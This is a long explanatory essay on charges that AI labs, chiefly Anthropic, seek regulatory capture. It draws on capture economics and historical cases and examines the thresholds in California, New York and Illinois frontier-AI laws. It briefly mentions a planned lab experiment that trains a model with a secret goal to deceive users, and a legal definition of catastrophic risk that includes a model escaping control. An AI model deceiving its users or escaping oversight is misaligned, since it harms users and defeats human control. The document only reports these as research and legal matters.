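# Can AI labs argue for restrictions on AI without seeking to be its only builders?

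## What are safety-focused AI labs accused of?

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems also ask governments to restrict those systems. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does so most insistently and draws the most criticism for it. Its critics accuse it of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules or their enforcement to benefit the regulated firms at the public's expense. They say strict rules on AI would shut out smaller competitors and leave the technology with one or a few companies. Anthropic says the rules it supports bind Anthropic most. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also taken part in the debate, and OpenAI has argued both sides at different times.

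### The exchange of August 2026

In August 2026, Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, appeared on *All-In*, a podcast co-hosted by David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former "AI czar". *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Baker said "multiple people I trust" had told him that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said something to the effect that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point."

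This is hearsay. Baker did not claim to have heard Amodei say it, and he described his sources only as people he trusted. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sholto Douglas, who works on Anthropic's technical infrastructure, called it completely false. According to Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*, Douglas cited an essay that Amodei had published in January as proof that the company fears concentrated economic power. Baker thanked Douglas for the correction, but added that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it because it fitted Amodei's public message. Within days, then, the accusation had come to rest on whether people found the remark believable, which is evidence about Amodei's reputation but only weak evidence about his plans. Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself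 had not directly addressed the quotation.

Baker's larger point, as TechFeed summarised it, was that if AI is dangerous, either a few companies and politicians control it because it is too dangerous to spread, or everyone does because it is too dangerous to concentrate. In a long post on X, Amodei called this "a false choice". He wrote that courts can feel stuffy and elitist but still protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does, because a fair institution gives power to ideas instead of people. He added that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He cited safety tests that are stricter for the most advanced models and two Californian bills that exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost, though the extent of the exemptions depends on the bills' text. He also cited his preferred version of pacing, which would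 slow improvements in the most capable models so that safety work can keep up, but would not limit companies that are still catching up.

Sacks replied in a string of posts that a federal agency that tested models before release would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. He argued that it would delay American companies while Chinese ones carried on. In Sacks's summary, Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies thought it was "too powerful to centralize". Both men think it matters a great deal who holds this technology, but they disagree about whether a public institution can restrain the holder or will end up working for him.

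### Frontier labs and open-weight models

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A safety-focused lab is a frontier lab that cites reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason it exists and argues publicly for restrictions. Anthropic is the standard example. Its seven founders all left OpenAI, by their own account, to build a company that put safety first. Vox's July 2023 report *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* shows why such a company thinks it must build the technology it considers dangerous. Some safety tests on advanced models require having one, and an Anthropic team was planning a test in which it would give a version of Claude a secret goal and train it to deceive its users, to find out whether the usual training methods would remove the deception.

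Few companies can afford to train a leading AI model. To train one, a developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the parameters, or weights). Performance improves fairly predictably as developers add computing power and data, a pattern researchers call the scaling laws, so a company hoping to match the leaders must expect to spend roughly as much as they do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The sums have grown since then. Anthropic raised over $80 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and the NDTV column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* expected part of that to go on more computing power. Amodei thinks AI concentrates power for this reason, with or without regulation.

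Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers and customers pay for access, which is how Anthropic makes money. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Amodei argues that open weights only move power towards whoever owns the most chips, and that the frontier labs own many of them. That seems right for building new models. It is less convincing for using them, since a start-up that can download a strong model no longer has to rent one from Anthropic, and this is the competition his critics have in mind.

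### How the charge grew

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the country should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. A licensing requirement is an obvious barrier to entry. Altman wrote on Twitter that week that regulatory capture was bad and that regulators should leave models below the threshold alone, but the suspicion that he wanted to keep out competitors remained.

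Investors and advocates of open models quickly made this accusation. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs AI start-ups, argued in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the campaign for AI rules included both sincere believers and executives who stood to gain a government-protected cartel. In October 2023, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying that would leave a handful of companies in control of AI. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was publishing the weights of its own models. Anthropic was one of several targets at this stage.

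Anthropic became the main target in October 2025. Jack Clark, one of its founders, published an essay comparing advanced AI to a creature that its makers do not fully understand, and admitted he was afraid. David Sacks, then at the White House, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

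The background to this accusation was SB 53, a Californian law that requires AI developers to publish safety information and protects whistleblowers. The governor had signed it a few weeks earlier, and Anthropic was the only major AI company to have publicly supported it. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard and had backed a state law only because Congress was slow. He also said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would help everybody.

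In 2026 critics extended the charge to most of Anthropic's policy proposals. On 24 July a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta urged Washington in a public letter not to restrict open-weight models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by early August. Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign. Amodei wrote that his company had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, a crackdown on the large-scale copying of advanced models by training on their outputs, and compulsory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The letter's signatories also had businesses to protect. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and Nvidia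 sells the chips on which open models run.

After Amodei published his proposal for pacing in September, critics began using the word "cartel" again. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, allowed that Amodei might mean well but said his plan would mostly benefit established companies. By November, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) had described Anthropic's support for limits on chip exports to China as part of the same scheme.

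Other critics complain that Anthropic asks for too little. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to a draft federal bill that reached the press after the company shared it with a few congressional offices. The draft would have overridden some state laws on AI safety, and he thought the federal standard it offered in exchange was far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that some safety experts said the principles for legislation Amodei set out on 30 November would not stop the most dangerous advances. Rules that are too soft on the firms they regulate are also a form of capture. A single bill could burden newcomers in one clause and free incumbents from state law in another, so critics need to specify which clause they object to.

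### Four claims under one name

People in this dispute use the phrase "regulatory capture" for at least four different claims:

1. The lab wants to be the only builder of the most capable AI.
2. The lab wants rules that keep rivals out.
3. The lab's rules would keep rivals out, whatever the lab wants.
4. The lab's self-interest distorts its judgement of how dangerous AI is.

Baker's story concerns only the wish to be the sole builder, and the public evidence for that wish is poor. Relevant evidence would include internal plans, first-hand testimony from someone Amodei had told, or a pattern of trying to deny competitors chips and money. The nearest thing on the public record is Anthropic's support for chip controls, but these are aimed at China and leave American rivals free to buy. The company's stated strategy suggests a smaller ambition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part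 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company adopts good practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works better for the company in the lead, which is a reason to want to be first, but the strategy needs competitors to do the copying. This is Amodei's own description of his motives, so it is weak evidence.

Even if Baker's informants made the whole thing up and De Marigny's denial is entirely true, a lab that doesn't want to be the only builder can still lobby for a rule because it will hurt a particular rival. It can also back a rule in good faith and misjudge how it will affect small companies, or talk itself into a convenient view of the danger.

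Whether a lab wants rules that exclude rivals is still a question about intention, but bill drafts, requests for amendments and political spending are better evidence than essays, especially where safety and profit conflict. In one such case, Amodei accepted that a ban on open weights would shield American labs like his from competition, said that this had "never been my goal", and opposed the ban. That counts somewhat in his favour. A critic can fairly reply that compulsory testing might partly shield these labs too, and would be less embarrassing to support. The way to find out is to see whether Anthropic would accept a testing rule designed so that a small open-weight developer could afford to pass.

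Some criticism concerns the effects of the rules rather than the labs' motives. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser who attacked Anthropic in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), explicitly set Amodei's motives aside. He argued that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complicated compliance programme. One can check these claims against the text of a law, the cost of obeying it, and the number of companies that enter the market before and after. Economists have long studied when such rules protect the firms they regulate.

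Kahn answers critics like Miller by pointing to San Francisco's restaurants. The city regulates them heavily, and big chains probably find the rules easier to follow, yet it still has more than 3,000. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can probably pay for an audit too. The queue Sacks warns about is a more serious worry for such a company, because months of waiting could cost it far more than the test. The effect on a ten-person start-up depends on whether the rule covers it at all.

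Critics can suspect safety-focused labs of biased judgement without accusing anyone of bad faith. The NDTV columnist estimated that each Anthropic founder held about $20 billion, which would give even sincere believers in safety a huge financial interest in the company's growth. Former employees also told the columnist that it was hard to contradict the company's view on existential risk. It is less clear how the founders' financial interest would bias their judgement. Sacks thinks Anthropic exaggerates the risks, while the columnist has the opposite worry, that founders with so much at stake will always find a reason why building faster is the safe option.

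It would help to decide between them if we checked the labs' forecasts against what happens, compared their warnings with risk estimates from experts who own no shares, and looked at whether a lab's warnings change with its finances. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, noticed that Amodei had softened his prediction about lost white-collar jobs, and that Altman had changed his tone similarly, as both companies prepared to sell shares to the public. The two men may also have learned something about jobs in the meantime that changed their views.

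AI labs can have a stake in regulation and still be right about the risks, and some of their critics share their concerns. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulating AI and thinks the current race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, which is why he does not want Amodei to set the pace. On the podcast in May 2025, Sacks called loss of control and widespread job loss "legitimate things to worry about", but complained that Anthropic had exaggerated them beyond the evidence. His remarks are quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that takes his side.

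## When does regulation protect the firms it regulates?

Economists complained that oil refiners, hauliers and airlines were using regulation to keep out competitors long before anyone said it about Anthropic. They have worked out fairly precisely when a company can profit from a rule that costs it money, but they have been less careful about proving that this happened in any particular case.

### Why an industry might want regulation

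The best-known version of the argument is by the economist George Stigler. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argues that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves their interests. An industry can try to use the government's power to coerce, which companies lack, to get a subsidy, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products (such as margarine, in the case of butter producers) or fix prices.

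Stigler thought control over entry was often worth more to an industry than a cash subsidy, because new firms would enter to share the subsidy. American quotas on imported oil cost the country about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much, but they would have had to split it with every newcomer. Voters put up with such schemes because each loses only a little, and finding out about the loss takes more effort than it is worth. The industry has a lot at stake, and it can offer political parties votes and money.

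Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. He found higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long (so trucks competed less with the railways) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. He also expected states to license an occupation earlier if it had more members and more of them lived in cities. When he tested this, over half of the results were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that they were not robust.

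Later readers have made Stigler's article broader and simpler than it was. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five main weaknesses. Stigler also thought that small firms often do better in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. He was mostly explaining how an industry protects itself from outsiders. Critics of the AI labs usually make a narrower claim, that the biggest firms gain at the expense of the smaller ones.

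Stigler said little about people who want a rule because they think it is right. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle 1983) includes them in its account of regulation. Bruce Yandle had joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. He was surprised that many of them already knew quite a bit, and more surprised that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in scrapping the costly rules that applied to them.

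Yandle explained this with the American laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they disapprove of drinking, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the laws because they make more money when their legal competitors are closed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called this a "perhaps novel but crude theory". Marc Andreessen used the same labels in 2023 when he attacked the campaign for AI rules.

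The theory helps explain how a law gets passed, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to pass it, because the Baptists may be right about alcohol even if others profit from a ban. The two groups are also separate people in the theory, but an AI executive who fears the technology and owns shares in his company may belong to both.

### How a costly rule can raise profits

Salop and Scheffman (1983) pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm may do better by raising its rivals' costs than by predatory pricing, the traditional concern of antitrust lawyers. In predatory pricing, a large firm cuts its prices to drive out its rivals and hopes to recover the losses later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to lose money first, and the rivals don't have to go bankrupt. They produce less because each unit costs them more, and the leading firm can immediately raise its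 price or take some of their customers. One of the paper's examples was a compulsory product standard, which might exclude rivals while costing the leader almost nothing.

Suppose a leading firm sells 100 units at a price of 10. Each unit costs 8 to make, so its profit is 200. A new safety rule adds 0.5 to its unit cost and 2 to its rivals', perhaps because the leader already does most of what the rule requires. The rivals cut their output and the price rises to 11. The leader now sells only 90 units, but it makes 2.5 on each instead of 2, so its profit rises to 225. At the new price, any sales above 80 units would have increased its profit.

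If the same rule binds only the leader, its rivals' costs do not change. They will take its customers if it tries to pass on all of its extra cost, so the price rises only slightly, to 10.1. The leader sells 85 units, and its profit falls to 136.

| | Price | Leader's unit cost | Leader's sales | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 8 | 100 | 200 |
| Rule binds everyone, and rivals pay more per unit | 11 | 8.5 | 90 | 225 |
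| Rule binds only the leader | 10.1 | 8.5 | 85 | 136 |

The rule adds 0.5 to the leader's unit cost in both cases. The leader's chief executive could truthfully tell a legislature that the rule will be expensive for the company and, in the first case, still hope it passes. Whether the leader gains or loses depends on which other firms the rule covers and what they have to pay.

Salop and Scheffman also worked out a general condition. If the leader keeps its output where it was, it gains when the price rises by more than its own average cost. For small changes, their model gives the price rise as follows:

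price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × r)]

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. When the price rises by 1 per cent, buyers cut their purchases by e per cent and rivals increase their output by r per cent. The leader's share of the market is s, a number between 0 and 1.

If the leader has half the market and e and r are both 1, an increase of 2 in the rivals' costs raises the price by about 0.67. That is more than the 0.5 increase in the leader's own costs, so the leader profits from the rule. If the leader already has 90 per cent of the market, the price rises by only about 0.18 and the leader doesn't profit. Small rivals make too little of the product for their costs to move the price much. A firm that dominant has more reason to keep new competitors out than to raise the costs of the few it already has.

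Much of the cost of regulation does not depend on how much a firm sells. A company with a thousand customers may have to write the same report, and pay for much the same audit, as a company with ten million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the older theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with each unit produced. A fixed cost does not make the next unit more expensive to produce, so it gives a firm no direct reason to raise its price, but it does affect the firm's decision to enter the market or stay in it.

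If an annual audit costs every firm 20, the leader that earns 200 loses a tenth of its profit, while a rival that sells 10 units at the same margin of 2 loses all of its profit. If that rival closes and its customers move to the leader, the leader recovers the 20. If the same happens with a second rival of that size, the leader earns more than it did before the audit.

Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, sees this pattern in American drug approval and banking. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he argues that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small ones, and that the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. The number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, however, which weakens the banking example. Peltzman accepts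 that such rules may do more good than harm, but argues that they can reduce competition even as they make people safer. Legislators can reduce the harm to competition by exempting small firms, which is the purpose of the coverage thresholds in AI laws (the levels of computing power, training cost or revenue above which a law applies to a developer).

### How to tell whether an industry captured a rule

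Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that scholars had too often settled for a plausible story about how a rule benefits a big company. They proposed a stricter test, under which showing that a company had a motive or made a profit is not enough. Anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest is, in a form that evidence could prove wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. Finally, they should show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

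In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. Olney wrote that the commission could be "of great use to the railroads", because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Scholars have repeatedly quoted his letter as proof of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen. Only the commission's decisions can show whether it came round to the railways' view.

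The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to workplace limits on cotton dust once they had complied, presumably because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answer that the limits might instead have survived because of inertia, public support, or the difficulty of changing any law in the United States.

At least one textbook case of regulatory capture has little evidence behind it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed existing stations that wanted to limit competition. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found "essentially zero" evidence of capture. Listeners, manufacturers and every other major group had supported the decision.

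Carpenter and Moss admit that their test will miss some real cases. Companies rarely write down that they want to harm the public, and an executive who hopes a rule will exclude a rival can call it a safety measure in his own memos. The high standard of proof makes sense for a historian, but a legislator voting on a bill next month can't wait for the archives to open and would do better to ask who will pay what under the bill.

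A rule may be worth keeping even if an industry has shaped it in its own favor. Carpenter and Moss call such capture "strong" if the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, and "weak" if the rule still does more good than harm. Suppose a rule prevents $100 million of harm and costs $60 million to run and obey. If the industry's influence wastes $25 million, the public still gains $15 million and should try to repair the rule. If it wastes $50 million, the public loses $10 million.

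Stigler's followers mostly looked for rules that were too hard on newcomers. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry weakens regulation instead. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Moss and Carpenter think that efforts to weaken regulation are now probably much more common than efforts to expand it. Weakening it is also easier to organise, because weak rules save every firm money, whereas a barrier to entry helps some firms in an industry and hurts others. An AI company that wants a weak federal law to override stricter state ones therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as one that asks for compulsory audits.

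### Airlines, medicines and meat

The Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the closest thing to a proven American case. It controlled routes and fares on interstate flights, and Stigler observed in 1971 that it had not allowed any new trunk airlines, meaning large carriers on the main routes, since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss think it comes closest of any American agency to meeting their standard. They quote a Justice Department official who told a Senate hearing in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they were supposed to regulate. Even so, they find proof of what the airlines intended and did elusive.

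In 1978 Congress began to remove the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares, and it later closed the board, but it left the safety rules in place. A new airline still had to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration about its aircraft, crews and maintenance before it could carry passengers. New airlines entered anyway, among them People Express and America West, and Southwest expanded beyond Texas. Yandle noted that by 1983 some airline executives wanted protection from the uncertainties of unregulated prices. Many of the new companies later failed or merged, but safety certification had not prevented them from starting.

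The old system kept airlines out because officials could reject a competent applicant if they thought the public did not need another carrier. Under safety certification, officials judge only whether the applicant can fly safely. It matters which of these powers an AI bill creates. But a safety test with vague standards or a very long queue gives officials much the same power as the old system, because they can keep a company waiting. This is the serious point behind David Sacks's joke about a "DMV for AI".

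Legislators can sometimes make safety rules easier for new firms to meet without lowering the standard. Makers of generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, once often had to repeat expensive trials that the original manufacturer had already done. Since 1984 American law has let them rely on the original evidence if they show that their copy delivers the same drug to the body in the same way. Generics' share of American prescriptions has since risen from about 20% to about 90%. The law also benefited the original manufacturers by lengthening some patents.

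Meat inspection doesn't fit neatly into either story. In the 1880s a few Chicago companies began sending refrigerated beef across the United States and put many local slaughterers out of business. The local firms accused them of selling diseased meat. Several European governments had meanwhile banned American pork, citing trichinosis, a parasitic disease that people catch from undercooked meat. Congress passed an inspection law in 1891, which the economic historian Gary Libecap has traced to the upheaval the Chicago packers caused. The packers had good reason to want a government stamp, since it helped them reopen foreign markets and answer the rumours at home.

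Congress passed a much stricter meat inspection law in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the filth in Chicago's packing houses. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the large packers favoured inspection because it burdened their smaller competitors most. But the large packers fought a proposal to make them pay for the inspectors and won, so taxpayers paid instead. The law covered only meat that crossed a state or national border, so it exempted butchers who sold locally. It was probably hardest on mid-sized firms that had to rebuild their plants to sell in other states.

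Salop and Scheffman's arithmetic suggests that the large packers could well have gained more from inspection than they lost. It is harder to say that they defeated the public interest, because the inspectors still went into the plants, as the public presumably wanted.

### Data protection and the web's suppliers

For these older cases, historians have to infer from patchy records how the rules affected competition. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) measures week by week how competition changed under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which limits how companies handle personal data. Regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

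Most websites use outside suppliers to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. When someone opens a page, their browser contacts these suppliers' computers, so researchers can see which suppliers a site uses. The working paper *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) uses this method to study 27,303 sites. These were the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, excluding duplicates and sites that never loaded. The researchers' software visited each site as if from France, once just before the deadline and 13 more times by early December.

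A week after the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers by about 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares, which gives a number close to zero for a market of many small firms and 10,000 for a monopoly. This index rose by 17 per cent overall, from 146 to 171, and by 25 per cent among advertising suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time. With Google and Facebook left out of the calculation, concentration fell slightly.

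Websites seem to have reduced their legal risk by cutting suppliers, and they mostly kept the biggest names. That would increase concentration even if the small suppliers' services became no more expensive to produce, whereas the worked example relied on higher production costs. Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without a tool for requesting visitors' consent, which suggests that the websites, not their visitors, chose which suppliers to keep. A regulator that looked only at the cost of compliance would have missed the rise in concentration.

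The researchers had no good control group, because the law also covered foreign sites that targeted Europeans, and they had only one set of observations from before the deadline. They therefore trust the sudden change in the first week more than any later result. By the end of 2018 the overall index had returned to about 146, although advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated than before. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so the index may have returned to that level because websites noticed that nobody was enforcing the law, rather than because the market was recovering from a shock.

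The study measured market shares, not prices or how much privacy people gained. Johnson and colleagues also did not examine whether Google or Facebook had lobbied for the regulation. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a rule does not count as captured just because it favours two giant firms.

### What a company's profit cannot prove

The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, thought it impossible to imagine regulation that did not redistribute income. Anyone who looks for a winner will therefore find one, whether the rule is good or bad.

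In the worked example, buyers pay 1 more per unit once the rule binds everyone. They are better off if the rule prevents harm worth 3 per unit, and worse off if it prevents harm worth only 0.2. The leading firm gains in both cases, earning 225, so we can't judge from its profit whether the rule was worth having. We also need to know how dangerous the product was, how much danger the rule removed, and whether a cheaper rule would have removed as much.

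A real danger doesn't prove that a rule made in response to it is good. A legislature can respond with a licence that does little except protect incumbents, and the people who warned about the danger may be among those who profit. But their warning can still be right. The European governments that banned American pork had their own farmers to protect, and people could still catch trichinosis from the meat.

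## Whom would the rules that labs have backed bind?

Amodei says the bills Anthropic has backed leave small companies alone, while his critics say the bills crush start-ups. Both claims are easy to check because each bill sets how big a model or company must be for the law to apply.

The first test in most of the bills is how many arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An advanced AI chip of the kind Nvidia sold in 2023 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, so a training run at the threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

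Legislators like computing power as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows how dangerous a model is until somebody tests it. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and it doesn't show whether the developer can afford lawyers, so most of the bills add a second test based on money.

### The Californian bill that failed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The final bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered anyone who adapted such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. It required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable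 risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. If a violation did serious harm, the state attorney general could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.

An earlier draft gave officials a bigger role. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as it stood in April 2024, would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certification reports and charge them fees. The legislature later dropped the division, one of the changes Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain. Amodei now says the company was "ambivalent". OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owned their competitor xAI, supported it.

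Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### Three laws with two tiers

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to design a new policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 followed a year later. The law sorts developers into two tiers, as shown in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, so a small frontier developer controlled by a giant company counts as large.

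Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about them and how they prevent theft of their models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

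The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A lab with revenue of $30 billion a year earns that in about 18 minutes.

Under SB 53, a company decides what its framework promises, and the attorney general can sue if the company breaks it. This gives the company a reason to promise little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy. He takes this to show that a lab will file one document for the law and another "for real". The separate documents don't prove bad faith, since a lawyer would advise any company to promise less where it can be sued, but they do suggest that the law requires less of a lab than the lab says it requires of itself.

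The bill was stronger earlier in 2025. One version required annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also let companies withhold their assessments of internal models from the public. These changes eased the burden on the biggest companies but did almost nothing for start-ups. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by signing up to federal or European arrangements instead.

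New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied its full duties to any developer that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's. The heavier duties now start at $500 million in revenue, and the penalties are $1 million and $3 million. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law when Hochul signed it.

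The switch from spending to revenue matters a great deal to new competitors, because a well-funded lab can spend $100 million on computing years before it earns $500 million from customers. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. The first version of RAISE would have treated such a company the same way as Google once it spent enough on a frontier model, while the final version does so only once its revenue is large enough.

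Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, uses the same two tiers but adds an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, or within 90 days of first qualifying if that is later. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* also lists a registration statement, a fee and a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register. Anthropic supported this law too, although the Daily Herald reported that legislators had amended it to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the audit's content and the protection of company secrets.

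### Does SB 53 "completely exempt" smaller companies?

In his August 2026 post, Amodei wrote that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt any company below a certain amount of revenue or model training costs". He put the threshold for SB 53 at $500 million.

He is wrong about SB 53. A developer that crosses the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million still has four kinds of duty:

- It must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them.
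- It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.
- It must not gag or punish employees responsible for safety incidents who report serious dangers, and it must tell them their rights.

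These duties are light, since any company that sells a model already publishes nearly everything the short report must include, and the clause on civil penalties mentions only large developers. But an employee who suffers retaliation can still take a smaller developer to court, and the judge may order the company to stop and to pay the employee's legal fees. Calling smaller developers "mostly exempt" would have been accurate, because only companies that stay below 10^26 operations are completely exempt.

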